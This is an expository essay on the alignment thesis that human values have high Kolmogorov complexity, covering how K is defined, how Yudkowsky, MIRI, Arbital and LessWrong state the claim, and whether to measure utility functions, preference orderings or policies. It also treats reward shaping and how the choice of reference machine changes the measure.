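# The claim that human values have high Kolmogorov complexity, and its formal difficulties

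## What the claim says and how Kolmogorov complexity is defined

The complexity of value is the claim that human values have high Kolmogorov complexity, meaning that no short computer program specifies what people care about. The claim comes from AI alignment, the field that studies how to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend for them. The Kolmogorov complexity of an object, or K for short, is the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs it on a fixed computer. Ray Solomonoff, Andrey Kolmogorov and Gregory Chaitin each published versions of the idea in the 1960s, and it is now the central concept of algorithmic information theory, a branch of computer science.

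Writers on alignment took up the claim because it affects whether a programmer could write an AI's goal by hand. If everything people value fitted into a few lines of code, typing those lines into a powerful AI would be enough. If it takes a great many bits, any goal short enough to type in leaves something out, and the AI will pursue the goal without the missing part. This is an intuition about programming. A mathematical statement about Kolmogorov complexity has no definite truth value until someone specifies which object the program must output and which computer runs it.

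### The claim in its proponents' words

Eliezer Yudkowsky, then at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence (later the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, or MIRI), presented the idea at an academic conference in 2011. His paper, *Complex Value Systems in Friendly AI* (Yudkowsky, 2011), uses "Friendly AI" to mean a self-improving and eventually superintelligent system that brings about a good outcome. Yudkowsky wrote that people new to the problem of building such a system commonly propose a simple design that allegedly suffices. He held that the problem is solvable, "but not simply or trivially so", and recommended that the system learn human values in detail and inherit them. His abstract makes this case without mentioning program length.

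A longer version circulated under the title *Complex Value Systems are Required to Realize Valuable Futures*. A reader on LessWrong, a discussion site that hosted much of the early alignment debate, relayed the objection that Yudkowsky was attacking a straw man, because nobody seriously proposes trivial goals for a general AI. According to this objection, even Bill Hibbard, who wanted machines that keep people happy, had a complicated goal in mind and merely described it badly. The objection has some force against the loose version of the claim but less against the stricter versions, which concern how much information such a goal contains.

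The LessWrong wiki's *Complexity of value* defines the phrase as "the thesis that human values have high Kolmogorov complexity". The entry allows for some compression, since the desire to survive, for instance, accounts for a vast number of separate actions and subgoals. But people also want other things, and the entry holds that these do not reduce to one another. It covers only terminal values, the things people want for their own sake, and treats them as the human equivalent of a utility function. It also concedes that perhaps only some human values are morally relevant and that these may form a tractable subset, a point later discussion tends to pass over. A person could therefore accept the claim about values and still believe that ethics is simple.

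MIRI's *Five theses, two lemmas, and a couple of strategic implications* (2013) lists complexity of value among five factual theses about AI, alongside the orthogonality thesis that a powerful agent can have almost any set of preferences. The complexity thesis says that "it takes a large chunk of Kolmogorov complexity to describe even idealized human preferences." The word "idealized" makes this a stronger claim than the wiki's version. It refers to reflective equilibrium, the preferences people would hold after judging their own thought processes. MIRI denies that such reflection would clear away accident and inconsistency and leave a short principle behind. The same passage calls what people should do a "computationally complex" object, an unfortunate phrase because computer scientists normally use it for problems that demand a lot of time or memory, and K measures neither.

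The longest and most careful statement is Arbital's *Complexity of value*, an article on a now defunct site for explanations of mathematics and alignment. LessWrong's *Complexity of value*, last updated in April 2016, and the Alignment Forum's wiki reproduce the text. The article considers an AI that is to do the right thing "without further looking at humans", and argues that its preferences would need to contain a large amount of data. If its makers gave it a simple goal, or tried to state its preferences in a small amount of code, it would not do acceptably right things in our universe. One of the article's summaries is "There's no simple and non-meta solution to AI preferences".

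That summary leaves several restrictions unstated. In earlier drafts, preserved on LessWrong, the thesis is explicitly about an "object-level goal", meaning one that refers directly to the events or states of the world a designer wants. This includes "make as much diamond as possible" but excludes "find out what people want and do that".

The word "non-meta" confused at least one reader, who guessed that a meta solution would be a neuron-by-neuron or molecular model of a human for the AI to run and question. The author replied with other examples. One was coherent extrapolated volition, Yudkowsky's proposal that an AI work out what people would want if they knew more and understood their own thinking better. Another was an AI that learns values from labelled data and asks about the cases it finds ambiguous. In both, the code specifies the goal indirectly. A short program of this kind would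 therefore not contradict the thesis, though according to Arbital, nobody yet knows a simple rule for getting from observations of humans to their true values.

The article also gives a formal truth condition, which differs somewhat from Kolmogorov's quantity. The thesis holds if, with viable and acceptable methods of AI development, there is no "reliably knowable" way to specify object-level preferences with low algorithmic complexity (another name for K) that would achieve enough of the possible value. K doesn't depend on what anyone knows. If a twenty-line program for human values existed but nobody could recognise it, K would be low and the thesis in Arbital's sense could still be true.

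"Enough of the possible value" makes a second difference. Let $V$ be a full specification of human values, and let $A$ be the set of goals that would achieve enough value if an AI pursued them. The wiki's claim is about $K(V)$. Arbital's is about the simplest member of $A$, that is, about

$$\min_{G \in A} K(G).$$

Since $V$ itself belongs to $A$, this minimum is at most $K(V)$, but it can be far smaller. For example, a person's values might consist of one simple principle that settles nearly everything and ten thousand arbitrary tastes that carry very little weight. A full specification of those values is long, but an AI that had only the principle would serve the person almost as well as one that had the full specification. So high complexity in the wiki's sense does not by itself imply that simple goals fail.

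### The three component propositions

Arbital derives the thesis from three propositions, with orthogonality as a further requirement.

**Intrinsic complexity** is the claim that value consists of many independent facts that no single simple rule generates. The article illustrates it with an imaginary conversation about "worthwhile happiness", in which each question arises because the earlier answers did not settle it. Programmers ask an AI to produce some worthwhile happiness, and it proposes a universe full of tiny learning algorithms that receive high rewards. After corrections it proposes a human brain with a wire in its pleasure center, and after more corrections a human in a simulated world. The programmers explain that apparent relationships ought to be real ones, and the AI asks what makes a relationship good.

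**Incompressibility** combines two claims. The first is that attempts to reduce human value to an elegant principle fail, as Jeremy Bentham's reduction of it to pleasure did. Arbital's reason for expecting this is that most long strings have no short description. This claim adds little to intrinsic complexity, since a large body of facts that no simple rule generates already has high K. The second claim is that no simple instruction will happen to steer an AI toward good outcomes, even one that isn't meant to describe value. This goes further than the first, since it is a claim about every member of $A$.

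**Fragility** concerns what happens when a specification is slightly wrong. Suppose an exact definition of worthwhile happiness takes 1,000 bytes, and an AI receives only 950 of them. The AI might produce none of the value, rather than the expected 95%, if the missing bytes contained the requirement that somebody be conscious to enjoy the result. One LessWrong draft allowed that the value could be negative.

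MIRI and the LessWrong wiki both treat fragility as a separate thesis from complexity. This seems better, because something can have either property without the other. Both texts explain fragility with the example of a telephone number, where getting nine of ten digits right does not reach somebody who is 90% similar to the person one wanted. The example illustrates fragility well, but a ten-digit number contains only about 33 bits, so it is extremely simple as well as extremely fragile. The person with one principle and ten thousand minor tastes has values that are complex but hardly fragile at all.

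A commenter on the Arbital article doubted that the degree of complexity matters much. The commenter thought it matters only whether what people want is so simple, and people are so sure of it, that they would irrevocably commit to one concrete specification in the near future. In the commenter's view they plainly would not, even if every human were certain of wanting only diamonds. The reply was that the difficulty might or might not extend to modest requests. If simple tests could separate good outcomes from catastrophic ones in everyday tasks, an AI that only carries out instructions would avoid the problem of specifying values. If even "paint all the cars pink" needs a long specification to stop the AI from filling galaxies with pink cars, that kind of AI faces the problem too.

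The claim is still used and disputed. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) cites Yudkowsky's 2011 work for the view that values are intrinsically complex, but it defines values as "systematic preferences", a wider class than the wiki's terminal values. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (2025) argues that the claim that human values are irreducibly complex is false because many values follow from others. For example, a person values a flu vaccination because she values not having the flu. This argument does little to refute the wiki's version, which already excludes derived values, but it is relevant to any version that counts everything people prefer.

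### The definition of K

Fix a computer or programming language $L$, the reference machine. It reads a string of bits $p$ as a program and, if the program ever finishes, outputs a string $L(p)$. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string $x$ on this machine is

$$K_L(x) = \min\{|p| : L(p) = x\},$$

where $|p|$ is the length of $p$ in bits. Milovanov (2026), in *Limit on the computational power of C-random strings*, defines it in this way and calls the machine a decompressor. The name is apt: the program is like a compressed file, and $x$ is what comes out when the machine unpacks it.

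(There are two versions. In plain complexity any string may serve as a program; in prefix complexity no program may be the beginning of another. The gap between them grows only with the logarithm of the complexity, so for an object of a million bits it comes to a few dozen bits and a constant. Nothing in the debate about values depends on it.)

The Python line `print("01"*500000)` produces a string of one million binary digits that repeats 01 throughout, plus a closing line break. The line is 18 characters long, or 144 bits at eight bits a character, so with Python as the reference machine, K is at most about 144. A string recording one million coin flips, with 1 for heads and 0 for tails, almost certainly has no pattern to exploit, so a programmer can do no better than to put the whole string into the program.

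Listing the object in full always works, and this gives a ceiling on K. Write a short routine that copies to the output whatever follows it, and let its length be $c$ bits. Put $x$ after it. The result is a program of $|x| + c$ bits that outputs $x$, and since K is the minimum over all programs,

$$K_L(x) \le |x| + c.$$

The constant $c$ depends on the machine but not on $x$. Any upper bound on K is proved like this one, by giving a program that outputs the string, since K cannot exceed that program's length.

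A counting argument shows that most strings have a complexity close to the maximum for their length. There are fewer than $2^{k+1}$ programs of at most $k$ bits, and each outputs at most one string. So of the $2^{1000}$ strings that are 1,000 bits long, fewer than $2^{991}$ have a program of 990 bits or less, which means that fewer than one in 512 can be shortened by ten bits or more. The exceptions can be hard to recognize by eye. The first million binary digits of pi look random, but a program of a few hundred characters computes them.

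Conditional complexity, $K(x|y)$, is the length of the shortest program that outputs $x$ when the machine also receives $y$ as input. If $y$ is a photograph and $x$ is the same photograph upside down, $K(x|y)$ is tiny even though $K(x)$ may be millions of bits.

Arbital's qualification "without further looking at humans" means that the claim concerns $K(V)$, with no input. Let $h$ be a large body of data about human beings. A meta solution is a short program that outputs $V$ when given $h$. If one exists, $K(V|h)$ is small, even if $K(V)$ is large. Some writers make the stronger claim that $K(V|h)$ is also large. Armstrong and Mindermann's *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017) argues that a reasonable account of what a human wants has high complexity even given everything the human does.

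### Utility functions, preference orderings and policies

K is defined for strings, and values are not strings, so someone has to decide what to encode as one. Decision theory has several candidates. A woman who buys a drink at the same café every day can serve as an example.

- Her **preference ordering** ranks the outcomes without numbers: coffee above tea, tea above water.
- Her **utility function** gives each outcome a number, with higher numbers for better outcomes: say 10 for coffee, 7 for tea and 0 for water. The numbers matter once there is risk. Offered either tea for certain or a coin flip between coffee and water, she compares 7 with an average of 5 and takes the tea. The ranking alone would not have settled it.
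- Her **policy** is the rule that gives her action in every situation. She orders coffee before four o'clock and tea after it, takes water when the machine is broken, and now and then orders coffee late in the day out of habit and regrets it.

The last detail shows that a policy, unlike the other two, includes her mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann divide the policy into a reward function and a planner. The reward function assigns a number to each state and action, and the planner maps that reward function to what the person actually does, including biases and errors.

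All of these are functions or rankings, and the definition of K can be extended to them. *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI* (2026) defines it for functions as well as strings. The complexity of a function is the length of the shortest program that returns the right output for every input, so a program for the woman's utility function would take the name of a drink and return a number. Functions whose values are real numbers need a separate definition, because a real number can have infinitely many digits and no program could finish printing them.

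### Why K was attractive

Claude Shannon's older measure of information depends on a probability distribution. A message that had probability $P$ of being sent carries $-\log_2 P$ bits, so its information content depends on what else the sender might have sent. Applying this measure to human values would require a distribution over all the values a species might have had, and there is no agreed one. K is meant to give a number for a single object considered alone. Milovanov notes that K makes it possible to call an individual string random, whereas ordinary probability theory applies the word only to the process that produced the string.

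K also takes the minimum over all programs. If $K(V)$ is large, then no ethical theory that fits in a short program captures human values, including theories that nobody has thought of yet. People who were tired of refuting simple proposals one by one wanted a statement this general. Its generality also makes it hard to establish, because doing so requires ruling out every short program at once.

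Kolmogorov complexity was also attractive because it links a program's length to its probability. If each bit of a program is chosen by a coin toss, a particular program of $n$ bits has probability $2^{-n}$. Something like this underlies the wiki's remark that a random AI is highly unlikely to maximize human values, and MIRI's similar remark about a randomly generated utility function. Neither text specifies how the random draw works.

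The proponents also do not say how many bits would count as "high". MIRI refers only to a "large chunk". Arbital denies that a list of widely shared human values, drawn up by the philosopher William Frankena, would fit into one page of Python code, and elsewhere uses 1,000 bytes as an illustrative length for worthwhile happiness alone. A page of fifty full lines holds about 4,000 characters, so that definition of happiness would fill about a quarter of it.

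Making the claim a statement about a number requires three choices. The first is the object, which could be people's actual preferences or idealized ones, expressed as a utility function, a preference ordering or a policy. The second is the reference machine, because a language with suitable built-in commands can give almost any particular object a short description. The third is how much computing time to allow. K sets no limit, but Arbital's requirement that methods be viable and acceptable does, and the article uses this requirement to exclude a hypothetical 100-state machine that would find human values by re-running evolution.

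## Which object is measured: a utility function, a preference ordering or a policy

A preference ordering, a utility function and a policy can all describe the same agent, but they generally take different amounts of information to write down. This difference can appear even when the agent is very small.

Suppose there are eight possible outcomes, and the agent is never indifferent between two of them. Eight outcomes can stand in 8! = 40,320 different orders, so a number that picks out the right order takes

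$$\log_2(8!) \approx 15.3 \text{ bits}.$$

A table that gives each of eight outcomes a utility, to a precision of 10 bits, takes 8 × 10 = 80 bits. If the agent has eight possible states and four actions to choose from in each, its policy takes 8 × 2 = 16 bits, since naming one of four actions takes 2 bits.

The utility table is the largest because it also determines choices between gambles, which the ordering does not. The policy is short because it records only what the agent does, not how much better one action is than another.

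These figures are table sizes, not values of K. A table size bounds K from above only up to a constant, the length of a routine that looks up entries. For tables this small, the constant matters more than the table size, since even `print(1)` takes 64 bits in Python. K can also be far below the table size. If the outcomes are numbers of paperclips and the utility is that number, `lambda n: n` computes the utility for eight outcomes or eight billion.

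The ratio between the sizes of the tables isn't fixed either. An ordering of a million outcomes takes about 18.5 million bits. Ten-bit utilities allow only 1,024 different values, too few to distinguish a million outcomes. Twenty-bit utilities are enough, and a table of them takes 20 million bits.

### Different numbers, same preferences

Let $b$ be a whole number with a million random decimal digits. If we add $b$ to all three of the café customer's utilities (10, 7 and 0), she still ranks coffee first. Faced with the same coin flip, she compares $b + 7$ with $b + 5$ and still takes the tea. Adding $b$ doesn't change any choice she could face, with or without risk.

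But K is now much higher. Any program for the new function must return $b$ when given water as input, so it can't be much shorter than the shortest program for $b$. A million random digits contain about 3.3 million bits, almost none of which can be compressed away. Multiplying all the utilities by a long patternless number has the same effect. For any positive $a$, $aU + b$ represents the same preferences as $U$, but its complexity can be arbitrarily high.

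So "her utility function has high Kolmogorov complexity" might be a remark about her preferences or about a silly choice of units. The natural repair is to define the complexity of the preferences as the minimum over all the equivalent functions:

$$K_{\text{pref}}(U) = \min_{a>0,\; b} K(aU+b).$$

With finitely many outcomes and utilities that are fractions or whole numbers, a utility function on a standard scale comes within a constant of this minimum. The scale assigns 0 to the worst outcome and 1 to the best, and places the others proportionally between them, so the woman's tea gets 0.7. If she is indifferent between all the outcomes, they all get 0. A short routine converts any equivalent function to this scale, including the simplest one, so the standard version needs at most a few more bits than the simplest. The constant does not depend on the woman, provided that the program already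 has the list of outcomes.

If risk doesn't matter, any increasing transformation of a utility function preserves the preference ordering, so the ranks themselves can serve as utilities. One short program converts an ordering into ranks, and another converts utilities into an ordering, so the simplest utility function for a given ordering has the same K as the ordering, up to a constant. The extra bits in the 80-bit table either describe attitudes to risk or have no effect on preferences.

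The definition specifies a number but no way to compute it, because no general procedure can decide whether two programs compute the same function.

### Changes to a reward function that leave behaviour alone

Many formal treatments attach value to single steps through a reward function, which leaves more room for meaningless detail. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) worked out how much in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*. They use a Markov decision process, a model with finitely many states and actions and fixed probabilities for moving from one state to the next. The reward $R(s,a,s')$ may depend on the state, the action and the state that follows. The agent tries to maximise the expected total reward, discounted at each step by a factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1.

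One change that does no harm is potential shaping, which Andrew Ng and colleagues described in 1999. Choose any number $\Phi(s)$ for each state and replace the reward by

$$R(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

Over a whole history, the additions cancel except for $-\Phi(s_0)$, which depends only on where the agent starts, not on what it does. For example, the first step adds $\gamma\Phi(s_1)$, and the second step, discounted by $\gamma$, subtracts it. $\Phi$ can be any list of numbers, including random ones. In a process with a billion states, ten random bits per state would add ten billion bits to the description of the reward without changing any decision.

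Moving reward between the possible results of an action is also harmless. If an action leads to either of two states with equal probability, a reward of 5 in both cases is equivalent to 9 in one and 1 in the other. Rewards for transitions that never happen can take any value.

(Adding a constant to every step, which *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* lists as unproblematic, needs a little care. It is harmless if the process runs forever. If the agent can end the process, a bonus for every step pays it to keep going.)

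How much the reward can change depends on what has to stay the same. Skalse and colleagues prove that an agent's preferences between gambles over whole histories determine the reward up to positive scaling, potential shaping with the same potential at every starting state, and changes to transitions the agent can't reach. These changes again take the total reward from $U$ to $aU + b$. If only the optimal policies have to stay the same, the reward can change far more. We can give each state any value, then set the rewards so that each optimal action achieves exactly that value and every other action falls short by any amount. The optimal policies therefore don't determine whether a bad action is slightly or catastrophically worse than an optimal one.

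Enlarging a class of equivalent functions can only lower the minimum complexity or leave it unchanged. Measuring "the complexity of her preferences" by what she would do in one fixed environment therefore gives a lower number, or at least no higher one, than also counting her attitudes to gambles. But Skalse and colleagues show that two rewards can be equivalent under one set of transition probabilities and unrelated under another: wherever the probabilities differ, the second reward can assign any expected value to any action, provided that rewards can depend on the next state. The complexity thesis is supposed to apply to AIs that change the world a great deal, so equivalence in the world as it currently works seems too weak, and the minimum should range over functions that agree about gambles, including gambles over outcomes nobody can bring about yet.

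### Infinitely many outcomes, infinitely many digits

The examples so far used finite lists and short numbers. Most real numbers, however, have no program that computes their digits, because there are more real numbers than programs. If the woman's utility for tea were such a number, her utility function would have no finite K.

Rounding removes the problem but makes K depend on how many digits are kept. Suppose water has utility 0, coffee has utility 1, and tea's utility is a patternless fraction between them. Each decimal digit adds about 3.3 bits, so ten digits take about 33 bits and a million take about 3.3 million. Nobody's preference for tea is exact to a million digits, so this part of the complexity comes from the precision chosen by whoever wrote the table.

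Economists have tried the more principled approach of admitting only numbers and preferences that a program can compute. Richter and Wong (2000) put the idea in *Computable Demand* as "I can't use a number if I can't compute it". *Computability of Preference, Utility, and Demand* (Richter and Wong, 1996) considers a consumer who chooses between bundles of goods, where each quantity is a number that some program can approximate as closely as required. A preference counts as computable if an algorithm, given the programs for two bundles, confirms that one is strictly better whenever it is. Richter and Wong prove that every computable preference of this kind has a computable utility function, and that every computable utility function represents a computable preference. So on their definitions, the ordering and the best choice of utility function either both have a finite K or neither does.

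Which object is measured depends on the definitions. Bridges and Richman (1991), in *A recursive counterexample to Debreu's theorem on the existence of a utility function*, reached a negative result about Gérard Debreu's classical theorem that continuous preferences have utility functions. Lopez-Wild, in *A Computable von Neumann-Morgenstern Representation Theorem*, addresses the corresponding question for preferences between gambles.

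Even where the equivalence holds, a computable strict preference does not guarantee computable indifference. An algorithm can confirm that two quantities differ once it reaches digits that settle the matter, but if they are equal it may go on comparing forever. Richter and Wong also show that a computable preference has to be continuous, which means that a small enough change in the bundles never reverses a strict preference. This excludes some values that can be stated in one English sentence, such as the rule that less suffering always comes first and pleasure only breaks ties. If suffering varies continuously, the slightest change in it can reverse the ranking, so no program computes this preference in their sense, and it has no K.

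A computable utility function need not have a computable maximiser, and this is the most important fact for the comparison with policies. The consumer can have a program that evaluates any bundle she can afford, yet there may be no program that approximates a best one. Richter and Wong rule this out by assuming that a mixture of two bundles is never worse than the worse of the two. Many people's preferences violate this assumption, since they like tea with lemon or with milk, but not with both.

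### From values to behaviour and back

With finitely many states and actions a best policy always exists, and a program can find it by trying every policy. Let $U$ be the utility function, $E$ a model of the environment that gives the results of each action, and $P$ an optimal planner, with some fixed rule for breaking ties. Put programs for the three together and add a line that runs the planner on the other two. The result is a program for the optimal policy $\pi^*$, so

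$$K(\pi^*) \le K(U) + K(E) + K(P) + c.$$

Armstrong and Mindermann apply a version of this to people. Their planner takes no separate model of the environment as input, so it must also contain whatever the person knows about her surroundings. Applying a planner to a reward adds very little complexity, so the policy can't be much more complex than the planner and the reward together.

There is also a cheap route in the other direction. Given any policy $\pi$, define a reward for doing what the policy does:

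$$R_\pi(s,a) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } \pi(s)=a,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

A program for $R_\pi$ only has to run the policy and compare the result with $a$, so

$$K(R_\pi) \le K(\pi) + c.$$

Suppose a reward function gives 1 to the action that a policy $\pi$ chooses in each situation and 0 to every other action. An agent that always takes the action with the highest immediate reward will then follow $\pi$ exactly. So every policy, however irrational, maximises some reward function that is barely more complex than the policy.

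This doesn't bound the complexity of what the agent actually wants. For example, $R_\pi$ rewards the woman at the café for the coffee she orders late in the day out of habit and then regrets. (A preference for short descriptions probably can't distinguish her real reward from this one, but that is a separate problem.) Her behaviour also can't determine all of her preferences. A 16-bit policy cannot determine an 80-bit table, and she may have strong and detailed views about outcomes that none of her actions affect.

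The result does limit one way of stating the claim. Anyone who says that *no* simple reward function is compatible with human behaviour must also hold that the behaviour itself is complex, because otherwise $R_\pi$ would be a counterexample.

### Perfect chess from a short program

People sometimes argue from the richness of human behaviour to the richness of human values. Chess shows what is wrong with this.

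A player who never makes a mistake can be described by a goal, an environment and a planner. The goal is trivial to write down: 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. The environment is the rules of the game. The planner is exhaustive search. From the current position, it lists every legal move, every reply to each, and so on until every line ends. The search is finite because the rules end long games in a draw. The planner then scores the final positions and works backwards, choosing at each position the move with the best score for the player whose turn it is. This process turns a score for each finished game into a best move for every position.

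A programmer could write the rules, the scores and the search in perhaps 5,000 characters, or 40,000 bits, with about one line describing what the player wants. A table of the moves would have to cover more than $10^{40}$ positions, yet all of it follows from that short program. Someone reading part of the table would find sacrifices that bring an advantage only forty moves later, odd exceptions to every sensible principle, and positions where shifting a piece by one square changes the best move. These would look like an enormous body of independent facts about chess.

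Running the search would take impractically long, but K does not depend on running time. Looking inside a player that works at a practical speed does not help either. Suppose that 40,000 bytes of training code, with a fixed sequence of pseudo-random numbers, produce a neural network that takes 500 million bytes to store. The network's K is at most about 40,000 bytes, because one program can run the training and print the result. The goal might take up 100 of those 40,000 bytes. If the training had used real coin flips, the program would have to include their results, and K could be much larger even though the goal was no more complex.

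Rearranging the first inequality gives what an observer could legitimately conclude:

$$K(U) \ge K(\pi^*) - K(E) - K(P) - c.$$

Complex behaviour is evidence of complex values only to the extent that the environment and the planner don't account for its complexity. In chess, they account for all of it. For people, both contributions are very large, because the environment includes languages, cities and other people, and the planner includes memory, habits and every systematic error of judgement. A person's policy could need billions of bits without implying anything about her utility function. Her utility function could still be complex, but the inequality gives no reason to think so until someone estimates the other terms.

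A record of a person's behaviour is a worse guide to the complexity of her values than her policy is. Suppose a café's coffee machine works on half of all days, at random, and a customer orders coffee when it works and water when it doesn't. After 10,000 days, the list of her orders contains about 10,000 bits and can't be compressed much. Her policy can be written in one line, because the complexity in the list comes from the machine's random failures.

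For some purposes, the policy is the right thing to measure. Economists who study repeated games often assume that complicated strategies are harder to carry out, and *On Kolmogorov complexity and the costs of carrying out strategies* uses K as a very general measure of that difficulty. The complexity thesis needs a different object because it is about what people want, not what a player has to do.

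### Complex values and complex outcomes

The complexity of an outcome is easy to confuse with the complexity of the values that produced it. The distinction comes from Wei Dai, a LessWrong contributor who worried that people had begun to assume that an agent with complex values must produce a complex future.

One counterexample to the idea that complex values lead to complex outcomes is an alien with all the values of a typical human and one more, a much stronger desire to fill the universe with matter in a state of pure pleasure. While the alien has no way to satisfy this desire, it lives much as a human does, with friends and hobbies. If it hands its values to a superintelligent AI, the AI fills the universe uniformly with this matter. The outcome is extremely simple, even though the alien's values are at least as complex as a human's.

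Dai thought that something similar might be true of people, in a milder form. Most human desires are easy to satisfy with a galaxy's worth of resources. If only a few require more than that, those few will determine what most of the future looks like, and an AI that had only those desires might achieve nearly everything people want. Dai added the condition that the values must combine by addition. If a desire that is soon satisfied instead multiplies the value of the others, leaving it out could ruin everything. The requirement that somebody be conscious is one example. If Dai is right, an adequate goal for an AI could be simpler than human values themselves.

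What about simple values and complex outcomes? Evolution offers the usual example, as a single standard, reproductive success, has gone along with an immense variety of living things. In the technical sense, though, there is a limit. Let $O$ be a finite list of possible outcomes. A program can go through the list, evaluate $U$ for each and print the first one with the highest value. For this best outcome $o^*$,

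$$K(o^*) \le K(U) + K(O) + c.$$

A simple goal applied to a simple list of options always has a simple best outcome, even if that outcome looks intricate. If several outcomes tie for best, some of them may be complex. For example, $\sin x = 0$ has the solution 0, but also $n\pi$, where $n$ is a whole number of a million random digits. Real options are not a simple list. If the possible outcomes depend on where every star in the galaxy is, then $K(O)$ includes the information in those positions, and a very simple goal can lead to an outcome that contains a great deal of information.

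### Whose values, and when

"Human values" could mean one person's values or everyone's. A list of everyone's values must be at least about as complex as the most complex individual's values, because anyone's values can be recovered from the list with about 33 extra bits, enough to pick one person out of eight billion. A single utility function for humanity could be simpler than any individual's values if people's odd tastes mostly cancel out or are left out.

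Combining people's utilities also makes the constants $a$ and $b$ matter again. For one person, multiplying all the utilities by 1,000 changes nothing. In a sum over several people, it makes that person count 1,000 times as much. Choosing the weights is therefore an ethical decision rather than a choice of units. A simple rule, such as running each person's scale from 0 to 1, adds almost nothing to the length of the specification. Separate 10-bit weights for eight billion people, with no pattern to them, would add 80 billion bits, quite possibly more than anything else in the specification.

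Then there is the difference between what people want now and what they would want after reflection. A person who is easily bored might ask herself whether she wants boredom to shape the future, or just happens to feel it, and decide that it is the latter. If reflection kept throwing things out in this way, idealised values could be much simpler than present ones. They can't be much more complex than what goes into them. If a fixed procedure $I$ turns present values $V$ and a body of relevant facts $F$ into idealised values $V^*$, then

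$$K(V^*) \le K(V) + K(F) + K(I) + c.$$

The facts may well take more bits than any other part of the specification. There may also be no single procedure. Two people who start with slightly different views about which intuitions to trust could reach very different conclusions, and so could one person who considers the same arguments in a different order. The specification would then need extra bits to identify which path to follow.

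The main statements of the claim differ on nearly all of these points, mostly without drawing attention to it.

| Statement | Object | Whose values | Present or idealised |
|---|---|---|---|
| LessWrong wiki | Terminal values, treated as a utility function | "Our" preferences, with no rule for combining people | Apparently present |
| MIRI | Preferences, and also what people should do | Human preferences in general | Idealised |
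| Arbital | The simplest AI goal with good enough results | Not fixed | Not fixed |
| Armstrong and Mindermann | A reward function together with a planner | One human | Present, by human judgements of rationality |

The wiki is read here as being about present values partly because its account of fragility describes the bad results as ones that "most of us would now consider as unacceptable". MIRI moves from preferences to what people "should" do within two sentences, and these are the same object only if people should do whatever they would prefer after reflection. In *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, Muehlhauser and Helm claim that it is difficult to specify what we want. This is a weaker claim than any in the table, and it could be true even if K were very low.

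Arbital frames the question as whether there are "value optimizers" scarcely more complex than an AI that maximises diamonds. Both agents would need a model of the world and a planner, so most of the complexity that makes human behaviour such poor evidence of how complex human values are cancels in the comparison. The remaining difference is roughly the extra complexity of the goal.

Armstrong and Mindermann's argument for high complexity doesn't fit this comparison. One of their reasons is that a reasonable account of a person has to quantify her biases and explain, for instance, why an irrelevant number seems to affect what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. This is a good reason to think the planner and the reward are complex *together*. But most of the detail about chocolate and wine presumably belongs to the planner, and an AI meant to give people what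 they want doesn't need to copy their mistakes.

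## How the reference machine changes the number

Let $V$ be a bit string that records one person's utility function, on a scale from 0 to 1, over a fixed and finite list of outcomes. Even for this specific object, $K(V)$ has no definite value, because it depends on the reference machine. The usual response is to cite the invariance theorem, under which changing the machine changes $K$ by at most an additive constant. How useful this bound is depends on the size of the constant, which for a single object can be as large as the complexity itself.

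### The invariance theorem

A machine $L$ is universal if it can imitate every other machine. In exact terms, for each machine $M$ there is a string $i_M$, called an interpreter, such that

$$L(i_M\,p) = M(p) \quad \text{for every program } p.$$

$L$ reads the interpreter, then treats the rest of the input as a program for $M$. For example, if $L$ is Python and $M$ is Lisp, the interpreter is a Python program that runs Lisp code.

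Now take any string $x$, and let $p$ be the shortest program that outputs it on $M$, so that $|p| = K_M(x)$. Put the interpreter in front of it. The combined string $i_M\,p$ is a program for $L$, it outputs $x$, and it is $|i_M| + K_M(x)$ bits long. There may be a shorter program for $x$ on $L$, but the shortest can't be longer than this one. Therefore

$$K_L(x) \le K_M(x) + |i_M|.$$

If $M$ is universal too, it has an interpreter $i_L$ for $L$, and the same argument gives $K_M(x) \le K_L(x) + |i_L|$. The two complexities then differ by at most

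$$c = \max(|i_M|, |i_L|).$$

The proof does not depend on $x$, so the same two interpreters work for every object. Müller, in *Stationary Algorithmic Probability*, calls the length of the shortest interpreter the emulation complexity of one computer on another. The name is useful because it makes clear that the constant is itself a description length. The proof also works for conditional complexity if the interpreter passes the extra input to the program it runs.

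### Long strings and single objects

The theorem is most useful for strings that keep getting longer. A program for the first $n$ binary digits of pi has to contain a fixed routine and the number $n$, so its length grows roughly like $\log_2 n$. For $n$ coin flips, K is almost certainly close to $n$. Switching machines can change either complexity by up to $c$ bits. If $c$ is a million and $n$ is a trillion, that is about a millionth of the complexity of the coin flips, and the digits of pi are still far simpler. So the digits of pi are compressible on every universal machine once $n$ is large enough, although how large depends on the machine.

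The choice of reference machine also affects Solomonoff induction, which predicts the next bit of a sequence by giving more weight to shorter programs that fit the data so far. If some program generates the sequence, the number of wrong predictions is at most a fixed multiple of the sequence's complexity. A different machine changes this bound by a constant, and after enough data the extra mistakes are a negligible fraction of all predictions.

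Human values are not a sequence of ever longer strings, but we could try to represent them as one by listing a person's utilities for more and more outcomes. Let $V_n$ be her utilities for the first $n$ outcomes on an endless list. If some $k$-bit program computes her utility for each outcome, then $K(V_n)$ is at most about $k + \log_2 n$. The same bound holds, with a smaller $k$, for an AI that wants only diamonds. Both complexities therefore grow at most logarithmically with $n$, and the difference between the simple goal and the complex one lies entirely in $k$, which the theorem does not determine.

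Kannappan overlooks this limit in *Kolmogorov Complexity, Solomonoff Induction, and the Philosophical Limits of Aligned AGI*, inferring from the theorem that K is "a property of $x$ itself". The proof establishes the weaker claim that K is a property of $x$ and a machine, and that changing the machine changes K by at most the length of an interpreter.

The same issue came up in the comments on *In Defense of Kolmogorov Complexity*, a blog post by the theoretical computer scientist Scott Aaronson. Aaronson was answering a reader who thought K was ill-defined. A second reader pointed out that a version of Lisp with a built-in command for printing Feigenbaum's constants, two numbers from the study of chaos, would give those constants very low complexity. Aaronson agreed that this dependence on the machine was a legitimate criticism. A third reader observed that little meaningful could be said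 about one string, or any finite number of strings, without reason to think them typical of some infinite set.

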